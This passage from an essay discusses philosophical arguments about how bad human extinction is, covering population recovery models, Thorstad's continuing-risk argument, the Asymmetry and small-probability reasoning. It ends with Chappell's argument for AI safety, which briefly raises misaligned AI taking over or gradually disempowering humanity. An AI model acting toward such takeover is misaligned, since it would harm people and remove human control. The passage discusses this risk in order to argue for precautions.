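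- In the Malthusian model, natural resources limit the population. After a disaster that leaves the land intact, each survivor has more of it, and numbers grow back to the old limit.
- In the social determinants model, norms about family size decide how many children people have. A population cut to a hundredth of its size may grow again, but it stays at a hundredth of what it would have been.
- In the Barro-Becker model, the standard economic account of fertility, a shortage of workers raises wages. This makes parents richer, but it also makes time spent on children more costly. With the numbers that Alexandrie and Eden use, some disasters reduce the later population by an even larger proportion than the present one.

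A nuclear war would also destroy factories and farmland. In a summary of the version published in 2025, Alexandrie notes that if a disaster destroys people, capital and natural resources in equal proportion, none of the three models predicts recovery. Each survivor would have as much to work with as before, so survivors would have no new reason to have larger families.

The next table shows how Parfit's comparison changes with the share of future lives that the 99 percent war prevents, assuming that peace would lead to 1,000 billion future lives. The gaps are in billions of lives.

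| Share of future lives that the war prevents | War gap | Extinction gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.92 | 1,000.08 |
| 25 percent | 257.92 | 750.08 |
| 50 percent | 507.92 | 500.08 |
| 99 percent | 997.92 | 10.08 |

If the later population stays 99 percent lower permanently, the war gap is 99 times the extinction gap, however long the future is. Parfit's ranking holds only if the war prevents somewhat less than half of all future lives. Extinction is equally bad in every row, since the two gaps always add up to 1,008 billion, but the 99 percent war becomes almost as bad as extinction if the population never recovers.

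Alexandrie and Eden focus mainly on how philanthropists should spend money. They assume that governments care only about people alive now and already divide their budgets so that an extra dollar would save the same number of present lives whichever risk it went to. Someone who cares about all generations should then compare disasters by dividing the share of future lives lost by the share of present lives lost. For extinction, this ratio is 100/100, or 1. For a war that kills 99 percent of people, it is close to 0 if humanity fully recovers and 99/99, or 1, if it never recovers. The ratio is also 1 for a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity and permanently lowers the population by a tenth, so preventing it would be as good a use of money as preventing extinction. *Beyond Existential Risk*, from the research group Forethought, argues more generally that events short of existential catastrophe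 can have effects on astronomical timescales.

These models are hard to trust as forecasts for a billion years. At a growth rate of 1 percent a year, 80 million people become 8 billion in about 460 years. A population that kept growing would eventually run into some limit on resources, with or without the war, and then the Malthusian model would apply. The loss is permanent only if the war lowers that limit, or if people keep their numbers well below it forever. In a forum comment, Chappell doubts that standard population models hold past the invention of artificial wombs. Still, Alexandrie and Eden have shown that the assumption of recovery needs defending. But their objection has much less force against people who care about ideal goods, because a permanently smaller humanity could still make great discoveries and build a just society.

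### Continuing risk

Even if humanity recovers, something else may destroy it soon afterward. Thorstad, in *High Risk, Low Reward*, starts from Parfit's comparison and argues that people who think the risk of extinction is high should often see less value in reducing it. Many of those who want to reduce it do think it is high. Ord, for example, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. (An existential catastrophe is either extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.)

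In Thorstad's simplest model, the risk is the same in every century, say 20 percent, and each century that humanity survives has the same value, v.

1. If we survive this century, we get v for this century, an expected 0.8v for the next, 0.64v for the one after that, and so on. The total is 5v.
2. Halving this century's risk raises our chance of surviving it from 80 to 90 percent. That is worth a tenth of 5v, or half of v.
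3. If the risk were only 2 percent a century, surviving this one would be worth 50v. But halving the risk would raise our chance of surviving by only one percentage point, which is again worth half of v.

Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth f times v, where v is the value of one century of human life, so even eliminating the risk entirely is worth no more than v. If later centuries are worth more (2v, then 3v, and so on), the maximum is v divided by the risk. At a risk of 20 percent, that is five times the value of this century.

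This preserves Parfit's ranking but makes the margin much smaller. If each century contains 10 billion lives, a 20 percent risk reduces F to about 50 billion. The extinction gap is then roughly six times the war gap, rather than millions of times. Slow recovery also matters much more. If the 99 percent war prevented more than about 42 percent of those 50 billion lives, the war gap would be larger. At this level of risk, Pettigrew's thousand years of recovery would be longer than humanity could expect to survive.

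Thorstad thinks the only viable way to hold both that the risk is high now and that reducing it has astronomical value is to accept the time of perils hypothesis. On this hypothesis, the risk will fall to a permanently low level if we survive the next few centuries. Thorstad thinks this is probably false. Parfit suggests something similar to the hypothesis in the passage that closes Chappell's book, where he says that our descendants could end the risks by spreading through the galaxy.

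Chappell replies in *X-risk agnosticism* (2023) that a later fall in risk doesn't have to be probable. We don't know which model of the future is right, so we should divide our confidence among several, including some on which the risk falls. He suggests this might happen because humanity spreads so widely among the stars that no disaster could reach everyone, or because safe and very capable AI improves our defenses more than our weapons. He says Thorstad is far too confident that nobody will settle other star systems within two thousand years.

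This reply can change the result considerably. Suppose we are 99 percent confident that the risk will stay at 20 percent per century, and 1 percent confident that it will fall to one in ten thousand after this century. If it falls, surviving this century is worth 10,000v. Averaged over both possibilities, survival is worth about 105v, so halving this century's risk is worth about 10.5v, 21 times as much as before. But if our confidence in the safer future were one in a million, that possibility would add almost nothing.

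So the dispute is about how much confidence the time of perils hypothesis deserves. In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a post on the blog Reflective Altruism, Thorstad calls Chappell's kind of reply the "nontrivial probability gambit" and asks for sustained arguments that the hypothesis is true. The post quotes Chappell as saying that critics have to show that such a future is vanishingly unlikely. Neither side can simply assign the burden of proof to the other. Chappell needs some reason to choose 1 percent over one in a million, and his two scenarios provide a modest one, since neither seems physically impossible.

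One worry is that this kind of reasoning would let anyone control what we do by promising a large enough reward. In Pascal's Mugging, a stranger offers an astronomical reward for your wallet, and even a tiny chance that the offer is honest seems to make it worth accepting. In another forum comment, Chappell says he is inclined to treat the chance as shrinking in proportion to the promised reward, but finds the stakes of human survival much more credible. In *X-risk agnosticism* he leans toward an extinction risk of about 1 percent this century, admits that his numbers are basically made up, and rejects both spending 99.9 percent of the world's resources on the problem and spending nothing. He adds that the case for reducing the risk may not depend on the far future, citing an argument by Elliott Thornley and Carl Shulman that the benefits to people who already exist justify the cost.

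### Risk aversion

Thorstad and Chappell multiply the value of each possible future by its probability. Pettigrew thinks this is the wrong way to choose, because it leaves out our attitudes to risk. A long future could be miserable, for example if a small oligarchy enslaved everyone else. He imagines a charity that works for a long happy future. For every six units of probability it takes away from early extinction, it adds three to a long happy future, two to a middling one and one to a long miserable one.

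On plausible assumptions about how good and bad these futures are, expected value favors donating. But a risk-averse person gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, and the charity makes the worst one more likely. Pettigrew argues that moral choices should reflect the risk attitudes of everyone they affect and give more weight to the risk-averse. If that is right, he says, we may do better to hasten extinction than to prevent it.

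Pettigrew takes his theory of risk from the philosopher Lara Buchak, but she reached a very different conclusion in a 2019 lecture. She argued that we should reduce the risk of extinction if we have to choose between that and improving the health of people alive now. So risk aversion alone doesn't settle the matter. Much depends on whether the worst outcome is extinction or a long future full of misery.

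## A utopia or a barren rock: Chappell's own case for the long-term future

How bad extinction would be also depends on how much we should care about people who will exist only if we make certain choices. Total utilitarians, who think we should promote total well-being, care about them as much as about anyone alive today. On the narrow person-affecting view, the happiness they would enjoy gives us no reason to want them to exist. Chappell rejects both views in his part of a book in which four philosophers debate effective altruism, the movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. He posted the passage online in 2024.

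Against total utilitarianism, he gives the example of someone who sees a child drowning and, instead of helping, resolves to have an extra child. The new life might add as much happiness to the world as the death takes away, but it doesn't make up for the death. Against the narrow view, he imagines that we would all be happier if everyone alive became sterile and we burned through the planet's resources before the last of us died. This would prevent a future utopia. On the narrow view we would have no moral reason to hold back, because a utopia is no better than a barren rock. (The example works best if everyone chooses sterility freely, since a defender of the narrow view can already object to sterilizing people against their will.)

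Chappell compares the narrow view to how we think about promises. You should keep a promise if you make one, but there is no point in making promises just so that more promises are kept. Similarly, on the narrow view, it matters that our lives go well if we exist, but it doesn't matter that we exist. He finds this bleak because it implies that we and our children are no better than nothing.

Chappell's own view combines strong person-directed reasons to benefit particular people who exist anyway with weaker impersonal reasons to improve the world by adding good lives. You should visit a friend in the hospital for her sake, not to raise total happiness. But when we choose between futures that contain different people, we often have nobody in particular to act for, so we have to rely on a general wish for things to go better.

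Even if creating one good life matters far less than saving one, extinction could prevent so many good lives that the loss would still be enormous. Chappell therefore thinks preventing extinction should be a very high priority even for people who reject total utilitarianism.

### The Asymmetry and the duty to have children

Many people who see no value in adding happy lives accept the Asymmetry, the claim that adding miserable lives makes the world worse but adding happy lives does not make it better. Philosophers often treat this claim as part of common sense. Chappell (2016; journal publication 2017) argues in *Rethinking the Asymmetry* that common sense supports only weaker claims that people confuse with the Asymmetry.

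Chappell's main premise, Awesome Lives, is that it is good in itself for awesome lives to come into existence. An awesome life is one of very high quality in whatever respects you think matter, such as happiness, loving relationships or creative achievement. He thinks people resist this premise mainly because they fear it would oblige them to have children. But an act can be good without being a duty. Most of us think giving everything we can to the global poor would be too much to ask, but we don't conclude that their welfare is unimportant.

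Pregnancy alone is arguably a greater burden than donating a kidney. In 2024 Chappell drew the parallel more fully, arguing that people can oppose forced organ donation because they believe in strong rights over one's own body, without denying that the lives of people with organ failure have value. Chappell also says in the preprint of *Parfit's Ethics* (pp. 114–115) that the benefit to a possible child is one factor in deciding whether to have children, and may decide close cases.

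The duty not to create a miserable child is much less demanding, since no decent person wants to have one. So common-sense morality can forbid creating miserable lives without requiring us to create happy ones, even if both kinds of life count. Chappell tests this explanation with a case that removes the burden, A Distant Realm. A colony of flourishing people will come into existence in an otherwise unreachable place unless you pluck and eat a particular apple. He thinks you clearly have a reason not to eat it, and that eating it would plausibly be wrong. He frames the choice as preventing the colony rather than creating it so that the duty is to refrain from doing something, like the duty not to create miserable people.

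Chappell accepts a Weak Asymmetry, on which we have more reason to prevent bad lives than to create good ones. He also agrees that existing people should usually come first. Suppose Ann's life is barely worth living, and you can either improve it greatly or create a new person, Ben, who would gain just as much from existing. Chappell thinks you should help Ann. One explanation is that Ann is badly off, whereas Ben wouldn't be badly off if he never existed. Chappell would find the answer less clear if Ann were already very well off. People who would still favor her can say that we should give extra weight to anyone who will exist whatever we decide.

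Giving them extra weight leads to trouble when the possible person would be miserable. We might let him come into existence to spare Ann some smaller harm. But once he exists he deserves full weight, and we could have predicted that we would regret discounting him. Chappell suggests that we shouldn't act in ways we will predictably regret. The Weak Asymmetry follows, because this principle allows us to discount a happy person's interest in existing but not anyone's interest in avoiding a miserable life. If we never create the happy person, there will be nobody whose interests we wrongly ignored.

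### The Epicurean fallacy

The philosopher Émile Torres, a critic of longtermism, argues for indifference on different grounds, saying that being extinct can't be bad because nobody would be around to suffer the loss of future happiness. Chappell calls this the Epicurean fallacy, after the ancient argument that death can't harm you because you won't be there when it comes. He replies that being dead isn't a bad state to be in, but dying can still be much worse for you than living on. In the same way, an empty world is neutral in itself but far worse than a flourishing one.

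This answers Torres's argument as it stands, since a loss can be bad even if nobody experiences it. But people who die had futures to lose, unlike people who never come into existence. So the comparison with death shows only that extinction could be bad without anyone experiencing the loss. To conclude that it is, Chappell still needs Awesome Lives or something like it.

### Two defenses of indifference

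In *Reply to Chappell's "Rethinking the Asymmetry"*, the Center for Reducing Suffering, which thinks reducing suffering should come first, questions that premise. It suggests that we approve of awesome lives because people who live them usually help others, and we find this hard to set aside. The premise may look less plausible if we imagine each of these people alone in a simulated world, affecting nobody. The Center also points out that even the best lives contain heartbreak, failure, suffering and death. If the colonists' lives do too, one could argue that you should eat the apple, since that would prevent all these bads and deprive nobody. Finally, resources used to create good lives could have prevented extreme suffering instead, and Chappell hasn't shown that the good lives could ever justify failing to prevent it.

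The first point has limited force against A Distant Realm, where the colonists can't affect anyone outside. They can still help one another, but if helping only means relieving burdens, there would be no burdens to relieve without the colony. The point about resources is better, because work to prevent extinction competes with other ways of helping, and Chappell doesn't say in his paper how to weigh a flourishing life against a tortured one.

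Chappell has since urged philosophers not to "valorize" the void. In *Does Suffering-Focused Ethics Valorize the Void?*, the Center replies that many people who prioritize reducing suffering also think happiness has value, and would prefer a genuine utopia to an empty world. Only minimalists, who think well-being is just the absence of bads, have to be indifferent between an empty world and a utopia without suffering. The Center adds that total utilitarianism has worse implications, since it implies that we should fill an empty world with torture chambers if we also created enough people with lives barely worth living. Chappell's hybrid view isn't total utilitarianism, but it could have the same implication if impersonal reasons add up without limit.

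In a forum discussion, Chappell argued that people who are indifferent to future happy lives have two options. They can deny that such lives have any impersonal value, which he considers implausibly nihilistic, or they can accept that the lives have value but deny that we always have some reason to prefer a better world. He conceded that someone might be comfortable with the first option, and that there would then be no further argument to make.

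Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, defends neutrality without denying that happy lives are good for the people who live them. She is replying to the philosopher Jeff McMahan, who thinks extinction would be the worst of all practically possible outcomes. She grants him that merely possible people matter for their own sakes, and that coming into a happy life benefits a person. But she thinks it doesn't follow that all their losses matter. On her loss distinction thesis, a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who sustains it exists in that outcome.

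The thesis implies the Asymmetry. A miserable child's loss counts against the world where he suffers because he exists there, but a happy child who is never born has her loss in a world where she doesn't exist, so it counts for nothing. So, other things equal, extinction is no worse than survival. Roberts restricts this neutrality to cases where no other available outcome would be better still for the extra people. Without a restriction like this, creating a person with a mediocre life would be fine even when you could have given the same person an excellent one.

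McMahan's counterexample is a distant planet that we could populate with a great many happy people and a much smaller number of miserable ones. If the misery counts and the happiness doesn't, it seems wrong to populate the planet. Roberts agrees that it isn't wrong, but explains why differently. On her account, each possible person faces a gamble well worth taking, and parents may take such a gamble on behalf of a child who already exists. She still thinks the world where some people end up miserable is worse than the one where the planet stays empty. By the same reasoning, a long human future in which almost everyone flourishes would be worse than extinction if even a few people were miserable, which is hard to believe.

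In the 2016 paper, Chappell had already criticized an earlier version of the thesis, which Roberts then called Variabilism. He said it seemed ad hoc to give no weight to the benefits of existing, and that the thesis gave the wrong answer in A Distant Realm. Roberts denies that the distinction is arbitrary. She also objects to "two-tier" views, on which enough losses to people who never exist can outweigh a loss to someone who does. Chappell's hybrid is one such view. Roberts says advocates of these views tend not to give an exchange rate between the two kinds of loss, and that having twenty more children wouldn't make up for mistreating the child you have.

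Chappell could answer that mistreating your own child is wrong for further reasons, which no amount of good elsewhere would cancel. But his own example was a stranger's child drowning. If the reason to create a good life were a thousandth as strong as the reason to save one (an illustrative figure, since Chappell gives none), we would have more reason to create two thousand happy people than to save that child. He could avoid this by limiting how far impersonal reasons add up, but then the length of the future would matter less, and the case against extinction would be weaker.

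### Small chances

Even if future lives count, one person can do very little to make it more likely that they will exist. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit lists five "mistakes in moral mathematics", one of which is to ignore small chances (discussed by Chappell on pages 43 and 44 of the preprint). Parfit argues that even a tiny change in an event's probability can matter a great deal if the event would affect enough people. This is his reply to the many people who say it is irrational to vote because one vote will make no difference. Chappell adds the example of nuclear safety, where we usually recognize that extra precautions may be worthwhile even if they reduce the risk of catastrophe by only a fraction of a percentage point.

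The standard approach to such cases is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. A 0.002 percent chance of saving a million lives is worth 0.00002 × 1,000,000, or 20 lives. Someone who took this gamble repeatedly would save an average of 20 lives each time. Chappell concludes that if something isn't worth causing 20 deaths, it isn't worth causing a 0.002 percent chance of a million deaths either. He calls ignoring that chance "a clear moral atrocity". The appeal to averages is less helpful with extinction, because extinction can happen only once. People who are cautious about one-off gambles could accept the argument for repeated gambles and still hesitate to apply it to extinction.

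A bigger worry is the one behind Pascal's Mugging, that a large enough prize can make up for almost any improbability. Roberts points out in a note that if extinction is the worst outcome, we might have to make everyone's life much worse for the tiniest chance that humanity will survive forever. Lewis (2023), in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, gives the example of a one in 10²⁰ chance of getting 10⁴⁰ units of value. This has the same expected value as 10²⁰ units for certain, but it seems odd to treat the two as equivalent. Lewis thinks the worry doesn't extend to risks of one in a million or higher, because we routinely insure against events that unlikely or try to prevent them.

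Chappell's estimate of the extinction risk this century, about 1 percent, is ten thousand times higher than that. But the chance that any one donor will make the difference is far lower. Suppose that a billion-dollar program would reduce the risk by a tenth of a percentage point. A donor who gives $1,000 pays for a millionth of the program, and so has about a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction. With 8 billion people alive, that chance is worth 8 lives in expectation, not counting future lives. If every donor ignored such a small chance, nobody would fund a program that was clearly worth its cost.

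In the four-author debate, two of the other philosophers press Chappell on whether a tiny chance of preventing extinction could be worth more than saving many lives for certain. He answers that this is basically undeniable if the probabilities are objective. That is an important condition, because nobody has objective probabilities for how a donation affects the risk of extinction. His practical advice is more modest. He doesn't know how we should divide our efforts between the near and the distant future, but he thinks society spends a negligible share of its income on reducing global catastrophic risks and should spend more, starting with research into what would help, which is relatively cheap.

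### Artificial intelligence

One risk Chappell has in mind is misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with what people want. In the passage he posted in 2024, he doubted it would take over the world. But he doesn't think any given nuclear reactor is likely to fail catastrophically either, and he still wants society to invest in nuclear safety.

Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, a post of January 8, addresses people who think the subject isn't worth discussing. He argues from four premises:

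1. Humanity will develop artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) sooner or later. We can't be confident that it is more than a decade away, and we should allow at least a 1 percent chance that it will arrive within five years.
2. The stakes are so high that we can't be confident humanity would long survive it.
3. Even if AI improves without sudden jumps, humans might gradually lose power over their own future.
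4. We shouldn't neglect credible near-term risks of human disempowerment or extinction, which call for urgent investigation and precautions.

He concludes that the risk from AI calls for both. He doesn't mention future generations in any of the premises. A disaster within the next decade would harm people alive now, so even someone who holds the narrow person-affecting view could accept the argument.

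The commenter fergusq rejected the first premise, arguing that superintelligence might arrive in any of a great many decades, so the chance for any one of them is far below 1 percent unless we have evidence to raise it. Fergusq didn't think the AI of the time provided any. Chappell replied that some decades are much likelier than others, especially one that has already seen surprising progress and in which a fair number of experts think superintelligence could come soon. He also stressed that giving something more than a 1 percent chance is very different from predicting it. He said that if someone at the end of history listed the hundred greatest periods of breakthrough in computer science before superintelligence, it would be incredible for the present not to be among them. If superintelligence were equally likely to arrive in any of those periods, the chance for this one would be 1 percent,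 which is roughly what his premise requires.

The commenter also argued that many companies, universities and governments already take the risk seriously, and that most safety research doesn't measurably reduce it. Chappell said he didn't know enough about safety research to comment. This leaves the case for precautions incomplete, because they are worth taking only if they have some chance of working.
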